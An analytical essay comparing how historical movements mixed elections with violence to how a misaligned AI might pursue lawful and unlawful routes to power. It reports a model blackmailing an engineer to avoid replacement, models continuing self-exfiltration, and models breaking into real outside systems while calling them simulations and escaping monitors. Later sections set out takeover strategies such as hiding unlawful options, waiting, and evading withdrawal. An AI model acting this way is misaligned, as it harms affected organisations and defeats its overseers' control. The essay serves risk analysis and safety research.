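Haass and colleagues applied it to about 350 candidates' home towns in Prussia, using police records of street clashes. In the six weeks after the election, a town normally had about a 21 per cent chance of at least one clash between the SA and communists. The chance was 27 to 57 percentage points higher where the local candidate had won a seat. The lower figure comes from the half of the towns whose candidates were closest to the line between winning and losing a seat, and the higher one from the closest quarter, which contains only 69 towns.

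With so few towns, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than these estimates. Even for the 27-point result, the usual margin of error runs from about 3 to 50 points. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Towns on the two sides of the line had not differed noticeably in violence before the election, and the effect disappeared when the researchers drew the line where the 1930 results would have put it. Their paper is an August 2024 draft that describes the results as initial.

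The researchers attribute the extra violence to the Nazis rather than to communists taking revenge on the winners. Police recorded who had attacked whom, and in the towns of elected candidates only the increase in SA attacks was statistically significant. But the estimated increase was 23 points for SA attacks and 16 points for communist ones, each with a margin of about 20 points either way, so the two may not really differ.

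The timing fits their explanation better. Violence fell in both groups of towns after polling day. It rose again after 13 August, when Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor, and rose slightly faster in the towns that had won a seat. In September Hitler ordered a report on the storm troopers' mood, and the SA's commander sent units a questionnaire. The Hamburg unit reported that morale had been very good until 31 July and had begun to decline the day after. Discontent was greater in areas with many elected candidates.

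The design compares Nazi towns with other Nazi towns, so it can't show whether the party as a whole became more violent because it did well. The SA might have fought more in some places and less in others, without fighting more overall. The study does show that a seat in parliament doesn't guarantee restraint when the party has no share in government and its armed men expected one.

### The IRA and ETA in election years

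McGrath and Gill used the Global Terrorism Database to compare the number of attacks by the IRA and ETA in eight election years and twenty other years for each group. The IRA averaged 45 attacks in election years and 85 in the others, while ETA averaged 94 in election years and 45 in the others. The obvious reading is that the IRA held back to help Sinn Féin at the polls and that ETA did not do the same for Batasuna.

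The list of years makes this reading very doubtful for the IRA. The election years are 1982, 1985, 1989, 1994, 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003, and the IRA was on ceasefire for all or part of each of the last five. Those ceasefires were tied to negotiations, so violence would have been low in those years even without elections. The non-election years include much of the 1970s, when the campaign was most intense and Sinn Féin hardly stood for election in the North. The list also leaves out 1983 and 1992, when Sinn Féin fought British general elections.

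Even without these problems, the IRA result would be uncertain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in a hundred. ETA's gap is less likely to be due to chance, but its election years have a similar weakness. All eight fall between 1979 and 1994, while the study runs to 2005, and ETA's attacks had declined by the late 1990s. In both cases, the gap may reflect the period of the conflict rather than the effect of an election.

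If leaders were timing attacks to suit their candidates, the change in attacks should be clearest just before people vote. McGrath and Gill compared the week and the month around each election with other periods and found no significant difference for either group. They suggest that leaders may plan over longer periods, which is possible but makes the claim much harder to test.

The same objection applies to their finding that Sinn Féin won more votes in years when the IRA attacked less. The correlation is very strong, at −0.88 for attacks on civilians and their property (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). But Sinn Féin's vote was rising in the 1990s as the violence fell, and any two things that move in opposite directions over the same years will give a similar figure. A better test would compare 1982, 1985 and 1989 with the years on either side of them, though three elections are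 too few to prove much.

### Elections and attacks on civilians

Taking part in elections may affect whom a group attacks more than how often it attacks. In *Votes and violence*, Heger (2015) studied armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1980 to 2004, as well as the IRA. Groups were less likely to attack civilians when they took part in democratic elections. Heger argues that such attacks hurt a group politically because they repel supporters and bring reprisals on its own community. One example is Sinn Féin's trouble after the Enniskillen bombing.

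This pattern would be expected if contesting elections restrained a group's violence, but it could also arise without any restraint. Groups that depend on broad public support have reasons both to stand for election and to spare civilians. *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, a study of terrorist tactics in civil wars, found that groups appealing to a wide public tended to attack official targets, while those appealing to one sect were more likely to attack civilians. The audience a group appeals to might therefore explain both whether it runs candidates and whom it attacks. Evidence that the same group changed its targets after it began to contest elections would be more persuasive than a comparison between groups.

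This restraint also has limits. A party that needs only its own community's votes has little electoral reason to protect anyone else. ETA's voters punished some killings and rewarded others.

### Armed groups beside peaceful movements

The studies above concern parties and elections. A larger body of research is about whether mass movements that use strikes, boycotts and demonstrations benefit when an armed group fights alongside them. Scholars call the armed group's effect on the movement the *radical flank effect*. In the positive version, the authorities deal with the moderates because the alternative is worse, which is close to what I have called leverage. In the negative version, the radicals discredit the whole movement and give the state an excuse for repression.

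*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. It counted a campaign as a success only if the campaign achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and was probably decisive in the outcome. It also recorded whether an armed group was active at the same time, and whether that group had grown out of the movement or was a separate force in the same country.

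Armed groups showed no sign of helping the campaigns they operated beside. Campaigns with an armed group beside them had fewer participants, and smaller campaigns succeeded less often. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, armed groups had no overall link to success or failure, but those that arose inside a movement appeared to lower its chances of success. Movements with an armed group inside them most resemble a multi-track strategy.

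Some of the causation may run the other way, because a movement that can't draw large crowds, or that the state has already crushed, may turn to arms out of weakness. The South African government had already banned the African National Congress when it formed its armed wing in 1961. Chenoweth and Schock also compared four campaigns in detail to see how armed struggle affected them. They judged that it harmed the unarmed campaigns in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961, and that it both helped and harmed those in the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and in South Africa from 1983 to 1994. Effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero even when they are large.

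They also explain why earlier scholars had often been more optimistic. Much of the evidence for a positive effect came from single movements in the United States and from short-term gains. For example, urban riots and the rise of Black Power brought moderate civil rights organisations more money. But the political scientist Omar Wasow found that in the 1960s and 1970s, American counties close to violent protests voted more Republican, while those with more nonviolent protest voted more Democratic. A movement's moderates can gain funds while the politicians most likely to help them lose votes.

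### From votes to power

Together, these studies suggest that violence can add a few points to a party's vote in the places where it happens, most clearly for nationalists whose voters fear the other side more. It can also lose votes, especially when it hurts people the party's supporters care about. Electoral success does not reliably make a movement's armed men less violent, although groups that contest elections seem to attack civilians less.

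None of the studies measures how a second track affects a party's chance of taking power. Chenoweth and Schock come closest because they count campaigns that brought down governments, but these were mass movements, not parties seeking office. The others measure votes or attacks, and votes can be a poor guide to power. The Nazis' vote share fell by four percentage points in November 1932, and Hitler became chancellor less than three months later. Mussolini became prime minister in 1922 with only a small minority of the seats in parliament. In both cases a head of state and a few advisers made the decision, and comparing municipalities cannot show what frightened or reassured them.

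To estimate the chance of taking power, researchers would need a large set of movements that used both law and force, including those that failed, and a similar set that used only one. Matanock found 21 groups in forty years that ran candidates against a government with which they had no peace agreement, too few for much statistical analysis.

Comparing towns also misses the greatest danger of an armed track, which is that the government may ban the whole party because of its militia. A ban removes the party's candidates from peaceful and violent towns alike, so the difference between the towns doesn't reflect it. A militia could win its party several points in every town where it fought and still get the party banned before the next election.

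## What lawful and unlawful means AI systems have in 2026

The members of a party with a militia can legally vote, stand for parliament, rent offices and publish newspapers until a government stops them. An AI system has none of these rights, so any lawful influence it has on politics comes through the people and companies that use it.

Under current American law an AI system has no rights or duties of its own, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Strictly speaking, then, only the people behind it can break the law, which makes "lawful" harder to apply to the system itself. Here, a model's means are lawful if a person could legally use them and the model's developer and user permit them. Breaking into a company's computers is unlawful because it would be a crime if a person did it. Conduct such as faking a result to finish a task may break no law, but it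 also counts as unlawful here because the people in charge forbid it.

### Users, persuasion and personal agents

More than a billion people use AI to answer questions, summarise the news and draft letters, which gives it many chances to affect what they think.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well AI models can persuade people. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27 per cent. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the argument to the individual, but they made the models' factual claims less accurate. The researchers told the models which side to argue, so the experiments show what a model can do for somebody with a political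 aim, not that any model has such an aim itself.

AI systems can also act for their users as agents, which are models that carry out tasks through other software. Agents can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. The user still owns the accounts and the money, and can disconnect the agent.

Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office. In Wyoming, the legal candidate was Victor Miller, a Cheyenne resident who ran for mayor in 2024 on a promise to let a chatbot make his decisions, and lost.

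### Laws against AI personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Corporations have it, so they can own property, sign contracts and pay fines. No American court or legislature has granted it to an AI system, and Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed laws barring their own institutions from doing so.

AI was almost an afterthought in the first of these laws, Idaho's. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts how the state representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah's law is similarly broad. It forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in artificial intelligence, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects (Utah Code, *Legal personhood restricted*). The law applies mainly to the government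 and not to private companies, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024).

Under Tennessee's law, which concerns only machines, "person" in the state's code does not include artificial intelligence, algorithms, software or hardware. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records a vote of 93 to 2 in favour, and the measure became law on 28 April 2026.

Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills of this kind since 2022, by AI Frontiers' count. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would go further than the laws already in force by declaring AI systems non-sentient and listing things an AI may not do, such as marry, own property or hold corporate office.

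The four laws have had little immediate effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. AI Frontiers points out that they do not settle whether AI agents could run a corporation, which is a legal person even though they are not. This gap matters more for lawful influence than personhood does, because an AI that can't own a bank account might still decide how a company spends its money. Banning AI systems from corporate office would close only part of the gap, since a human director could hold the post and follow the system's advice.

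People disagree about whether legal rights would make AI more or less dangerous. Rights to own property and control companies could help a misaligned AI accumulate wealth and influence, though AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them. Voting rights would be worse, because a company could create digital voters by copying AI systems. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, however, argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. A system with assets would have something to lose, and a court could fine it or cut off its access to computing power.

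Their argument resembles the inclusion–moderation hypothesis about political parties and has a similar weakness. Sinn Féin could pursue its main aim within the rules, while the Nazis wanted to abolish them. Fines would restrain an AI only if it could get most of what it wanted lawfully and expected the courts to keep functioning. Nobody has yet shown that legal incentives would affect an AI system's behaviour.

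### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual minister named Diella as part of his new cabinet. Diella had until then been a digital assistant that guided people through public services on the government's online portal. Rama promised that public tenders would now be "100% incorruptible".

Diella's title as Albania's AI minister gave it no power. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the presidential decree approving the 16-member cabinet did not name Diella. The decree instead made Prime Minister Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, so Diella could not legally vote in cabinet or answer to parliament. DW found no evidence that the system made decisions. Shehu's *World's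 first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that it was still technically a chatbot five months later.

Diella could not appoint anyone, whereas Wilhelm Frick, as a minister in Thuringia in 1930, could put Nazis in charge of the police. The political benefit of Diella's title went to Rama. On 18 September 2025, Rama gave the floor in parliament to a video of the avatar, and opposition members who disputed the result of that year's election walked out. Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, called the project a distraction that had the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy.

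Later events showed how far Diella depended on people. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed only to appear on the portal. The government rejects the claim. In December 2025 a court put senior officials of the agency that runs the system under house arrest or other restrictions, while prosecutors investigated alleged corruption in public tenders.

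In November 2026 Albania's prime minister announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella in a new procurement system, according to the news report *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. If officials came to rely on such a system to compare bids, it could have considerable influence over public money without holding any official title.

### The blackmail test of Claude Opus 4

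The best-known evidence of an AI model using forbidden means comes from a test that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic described the test in the model's system card, a report on safety testing, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in part on his weblog. In the part he quotes, the testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

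The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, it did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values, and more often when the new system did not share them.

Anthropic built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had more options, it showed a "strong preference" for ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people who would decide. Fortune (2025) fairly called the test "highly contrived". The 84 per cent figure describes what the model did when it could not plead, and is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary work. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the model would have pleaded and threatened at the same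 time.

Anthropic's researchers soon ran similar experiments on 16 models from several developers. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in June 2025, reports that models from all the developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. This counts against the suggestion that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, though a model's statements about its situation are not always a good guide to why it acts.

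### Four intrusions into real systems

In 2026 Claude models harmed real organisations in four incidents, which Anthropic examined that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models were supposed to attack practice targets but gained access to outside companies' systems. Each model's task was to find a piece of secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercises had misconfigured them and left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

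| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
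| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, and stopped when it found otherwise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort the task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it blamed them mainly on the faulty set-up and said the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

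The company's researchers later returned to points in the Mythos 5 run, edited the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the model without the task history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

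Anthropic calls the first problem biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It calls the second recklessness, meaning that they were willing to continue a task even when this could hurt somebody. Both problems were worse in some models than in others. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped only by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

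Anthropic found no attempt to hide the intrusions, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 looked for money and opened accounts on outside services, but it did so to finish the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

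In the blackmail test, a model tried to avoid being replaced at a fictional company, and in the intrusions, models tried too hard to complete an exercise, so neither was a bid for political power.

The intrusions were hard to find even though the models did not hide them. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later search of roughly 481 million found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that no real system was at risk. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better.

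### Newer models under the same pressure

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations to test other models. In one exercise, a model could find the secret information only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent.

The newer models are clearly better, but the real risk is hard to judge from these figures because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks only in simulations would be harmless, but one that convinces itself that it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, could cause real harm.

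In these exercises, as in the blackmail test, the model could obey the rules only by giving up its goal, whether that was avoiding replacement or finding the secret information. All these tests therefore measure how readily a model accepts failure, not how it chooses between a permitted method and a forbidden one when both could work, which is the choice most of the political movements faced.

### What followed discovery

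Developers made the first disclosures. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed its own cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other companies to carry out similar reviews. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain that case.

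Anthropic notified the organisations affected. It also tightened its monitoring and its test environments, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. It added tests for biased reasoning and for exercises with no permitted solution. Its earlier tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious. The company could not find a single cause in the training of Mythos 5, though in its experiments more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

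Governments have moved more slowly. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December. Since August the European Union's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If so, the Commission may have trouble punishing either company for what happened in a test.

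The companies would pay any fine, since the law can't punish a model. But a developer can retrain a model, restrict what it may do or withdraw it, which no government could do to a political party.

### Whether many agents act independently

In each intrusion, one copy of a model worked alone. But companies increasingly run agents in large groups, and the risk from a group depends on whether one agent's misconduct makes the others more likely to misbehave.

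The four incidents can't settle this, because none of the models was working alongside others. If agents in a team tended to copy one another's shortcuts, a company that tested them one at a time might see little cheating and badly underestimate how much the team would do.

Agents could copy one another in this way without a common plan, but only if they could see their teammates' work. Such copying also wouldn't mean that agents would join one another in something riskier, such as attacking an outside company.

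An agent may also defer to an earlier instance of itself. The Claude Opus 4 system card reports that once the model believed it had begun a workable attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, explains that the model deferred too much to its user, who in these cases was "a past instance of itself".

Agents can even go wrong together without any contact, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, each working in isolation, attacked the same real company. Anthropic's count of intrusions includes only runs that went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

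## The argument that a misaligned AI could hedge across lawful and unlawful routes

No AI system in the 2026 incidents was trying to take political power. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a later one is. It has aims its developers would reject, it wants power over people in order to achieve them, and it can follow a plan for months or years. It might gain influence lawfully, by advising officials or running companies for their owners, and at the same time break into computers or tamper with the training of other AI systems. The argument that this would work has five premises:

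1. The AI has several routes to power, each with a real chance of success.
2. It can work on all of them at once without overstretching itself.
3. If one route fails, the others stay open.
4. Whatever it has gained lawfully survives the discovery of its unlawful acts.
5. It needs only one route to succeed.

The conclusion is that an AI working on several routes at once would probably gain power. "Probably" may be too strong even if all five premises are true. If an AI tried five independent routes, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is only about 41 per cent, though that would still be alarming.

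### The case for many routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to end in disaster, tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer and brings humanity to ruin, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that the plot follows one arbitrary route among many. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the path, because nearly all paths lead to it. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

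One of the alternative openings comes close to a multi-track strategy. AI systems spread gradually through the economy, and people patch the problems that appear. Then, on an ordinary day, the AIs reach the point where they could exclude people if they acted together. Most of what they did before then could have been lawful.

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why the number of routes to power matters. He imagines an AI comparing its best way of seizing power with its best alternative. Its choice depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, how much it wants the power, how it feels about what it would have to do, how bad failure would be, and how good the alternative is. If the AI can take over very easily by a wide variety of methods, most of these factors stop mattering. It has little reason to fear failure, and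 if it is reluctant to lie or kill, it can look for a method that requires neither. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough to motivate the attempt.

If the AI has only a few difficult routes, all these factors matter again, and we can no longer conclude that it would try to take over just because power would be useful to it. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that very rapid progress would give a single AI such an overwhelming advantage. He doesn't think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and could help people guard against the stronger one.

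An attacker may not need an overwhelming advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, notes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Francisco Pizarro set out against the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, then took him hostage when they met. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

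Kokotajlo credits these men with somewhat better technology and somewhat better diplomacy than their opponents. He suggests that an AI might win in a similar way, by advising one side in a human conflict and ending up as the real ruler. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. When readers pointed to the role of disease, he conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's campaign supports the withdrawal, since it involved neither plague nor civil war.

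The conquistadors are good evidence that a small force can win by recruiting allies, but poor evidence for hedging. Cortés used diplomacy to recruit most of his army, not as a fallback in case fighting failed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, describes both lawful and unlawful routes to power, but it has humans taking them rather than a misaligned AI. They could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would normally stop a coup, or to hack into an army's automated weapons. AI could also help with what political scientists call backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power while working within the system. In one scenario, a head of state uses AI to win landslide elections and selectively prosecute his opponents. He also carries out a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to claim emergency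 powers.

That would be an effective multi-track strategy because the attack would give the leader a lawful pretext. But the leader in this scenario already holds an office and can give orders. A misaligned AI would have to acquire that authority or rely on someone who has it. The report briefly notes that a leader might unwittingly use a misaligned AI to stage a coup and later lose power to it.

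### An AI that needs no hedge

Yudkowsky, Soares and Carlsmith are mainly concerned with an AI that can choose among many routes. The hedging argument instead assumes an AI that pursues several at once because any of them might fail. An AI that could succeed by almost any route would gain little from hedging, because it could pick the safest one.

An AI would gain more from hedging if none of its routes were certain to work. But the claim that it has several good routes needs separate support, and a single weakness might make them all fail. For example, an AI that couldn't deceive its monitors would probably fail at hacking, sabotage and bribery. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems strong enough to have a real chance of succeeding by several routes but too weak to be confident of any.

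Even perfectly rational systems of this kind would be hard to predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state precisely the common claim that power is useful for almost any goal. He finds some truth in it, but also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. Control of a bank, for instance, would be more useful than control of a laboratory for some goals and less useful for others. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, but those agents have the least need to hedge.

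### What hidden aims would cost

Few of the movements in this history had two routes that could each have succeeded on its own. The SA could not have beaten the German army, and IRA leaders probably never expected to drive out the British by force alone. In both cases the weaker route was useful because it helped the other. The record therefore gives little support to the idea that several independent routes are often open at once.

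An AI with secret aims would also find it hard to combine routes as the Nazis did. The SA gave Hitler leverage because Hindenburg's advisers could see it and knew whose orders it followed. An AI can't bargain with a threat without revealing that it is willing to make one, and a developer who learned this would have a strong reason to shut it down. The Nazis, the Bolsheviks and the Irish republicans could make threats openly because they had announced their main aims, had large followings, and faced authorities who disagreed about whether to suppress them.

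A lawful role would be easier for an AI to use as cover. The Bolsheviks prepared their seizure of power through a committee that was supposed to defend Petrograd. An AI whose job was to write software or defend a computer network would have permission to enter systems it might later misuse. But the Petrograd committee was useful because thousands of soldiers were willing to obey it. Network access would not give an AI such followers, so it would have to do far more of the work itself.

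### Many copies, closely watched

The AI might manage the work of pursuing lawful and unlawful routes at once. Human movements were short of money and talent, and their lawful and unlawful efforts competed for both. Storm troopers had to buy their own uniforms, and Sinn Féin drew able people away from the IRA. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working day and night. An AI with that much labour could pursue ten routes without neglecting any.

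But those copies would run on the developer's computers, doing jobs the developer had set and could record. A misaligned AI would have plenty of labour but little chance to use it unobserved. Each additional route would also increase the risk of discovery by giving monitors another chance to notice something.

Human movements also lost people to internal quarrels, as when the Berlin SA occupied its own party's offices. An AI might avoid such quarrels. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat copies with a shared goal as parts of a single AI. They suggest that even AIs with different goals might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a successor they all trusted.

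Nobody has shown that AI systems can do this, and copies of one model don't always agree. When Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence that another copy's targets were real, the fresh copies were much more likely to accept it than the copy absorbed in the task. Two copies that had spent months on different routes might disagree about more than that. But disagreement would not necessarily save their opponents. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves while conquering Peru, and the Spanish still won.

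### Withdrawing every copy

If all of an AI's routes depend on one model, a single decision by its developer could close them all. The developer can withdraw every copy of the model, or retrain it to remove the aims that caused the trouble. No party has faced a common-cause failure like this. When Spain banned Batasuna, the party's members kept their opinions and soon found other ways to stand for election.

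Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company will want to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned AI. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The German establishment, by contrast, tolerated the Nazis partly because nobody could offer it a similar party with better aims.

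Withdrawal can still fail if the AI is out of reach. Cortés's campaign was illegal under Spanish law, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. An AI that had copied itself onto outside computers would be beyond its developer's control. Some activists have proposed a global "kill switch", a set of procedures for shutting down all copies of a dangerous AI. Salib and Goldstein think this may be infeasible, but say that even an unreliable switch would make an attack riskier for the AI.

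People might also depend on the AI too much to withdraw it. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most software, make most trades and would fight any war. People no longer understand much of what happens, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring. Christiano thinks the AIs in such a world could probably take over if they all wanted to. He thinks this is true even of the futures he is hopeful about, in which people have made sure beforehand that the AIs won't try.

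This is the best reply to the objection about withdrawal, but it changes the argument. An AI that people depend on too much to remove has already gained great power by lawful means, so it is no longer hedging between two uncertain routes. People could also depend on AI in general without depending on any one model. Companies often replace their models, and a competitor's system could replace a suspect one while the factories kept running.

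Replacing a misaligned AI would not help if the new system had the same fault. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could order one generation of AI systems to make the next secretly loyal to him, and so on through later generations. A misaligned AI that helped to train its successor might try to pass on its own aims in the same way. Separate developers might also produce systems with similar faults if they used similar training methods. So I think the common-cause objection is strong if only one of several models is misaligned, but much weaker if most of the leading models are.

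### Waiting until it is safe

An AI could try to avoid discovery by not using its unlawful options until it was almost sure to win. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then an open mathematical problem, but holds back because a proof would attract too much attention. AI in Context quotes the passage in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own video version of the story.

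History suggests that waiting could help a misaligned AI. The IRA kept its weapons for seven years after the Good Friday Agreement, and Sinn Féin lost its place in government over them, mainly because unionists knew the IRA still had them. An unlawful option that an AI kept hidden would not cause such a loss until somebody found it.

Training might teach an AI to hide what it does. Christiano gives the example of a system that disables a server and receives a low score when a person notices. The system might learn not to disable servers, or it might learn to make sure nobody finds out. He says it is unclear which it would learn.

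Developers can make waiting risky, though. They can stage false opportunities to seize power, as Anthropic did on a small scale with its fictional emails, to see what a model does. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) notes that an AI still in training could never be sure that an opportunity to take over was real. No government could test a party's leaders this way thousands of times. A patient AI also risks losing its chance because its developer may replace it with a model that has different aims.

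### Whether lawful gains survive discovery

Some movements kept their lawful gains after governments discovered their unlawful acts, as the Bolsheviks kept their seats in the soviets after the July Days. Others, such as the PKI, lost everything. A movement tended to keep its gains when someone powerful still needed it, or when punishing it would have damaged institutions the authorities relied on.

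An AI starts from a weaker position. It has no seats or votes, and the accounts it uses belong to other people, who can close them. Some of its lawful influence could still outlast it. Users it had persuaded might stay persuaded, and companies would go on running the software it had written. But this influence helps the AI only if some version of it survives to benefit, or if it has already arranged things to serve its aims.

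It might also win over protectors. A company that earned most of its income from the AI would be slow to believe bad news about it, and a leader who relied on it to stay in power might be too. Papen helped Hitler into office believing he could control him, and an official with an unusually useful AI adviser could make the same mistake. However, Forethought thinks people are less likely to use an AI for a coup if it is obviously misaligned. The AI's protectors might therefore desert it once its misalignment became obvious, which is when it would most need them.

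Whether lawful gains survive also affects whether the AI would break the law in the first place. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this works in Carlsmith's comparison. Suppose an AI values complete control at 100 and what it can obtain lawfully at 60, and that an attempt to seize control would succeed half the time. If failure costs it everything, the attempt is worth 50, so the AI does better to obey the law. If it keeps its lawful gains after a failed attempt, the attempt is worth

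(0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 60) = 80,

and it does better to try. Lawful success restrains the AI in the first case because it has something to lose. In the second it has no such effect, however large the lawful gains are.

### How much success is enough

The argument is persuasive only if "success" means the same thing throughout. An AI might have a fair chance of escaping from its developer's servers, becoming indispensable to a ministry or controlling a large company. But none of these would give it lasting power over people, who could still hunt down the escaped copy or remove the AI from the ministry. If success means taking control for good, each route has to lead all the way there and is much less likely to succeed.

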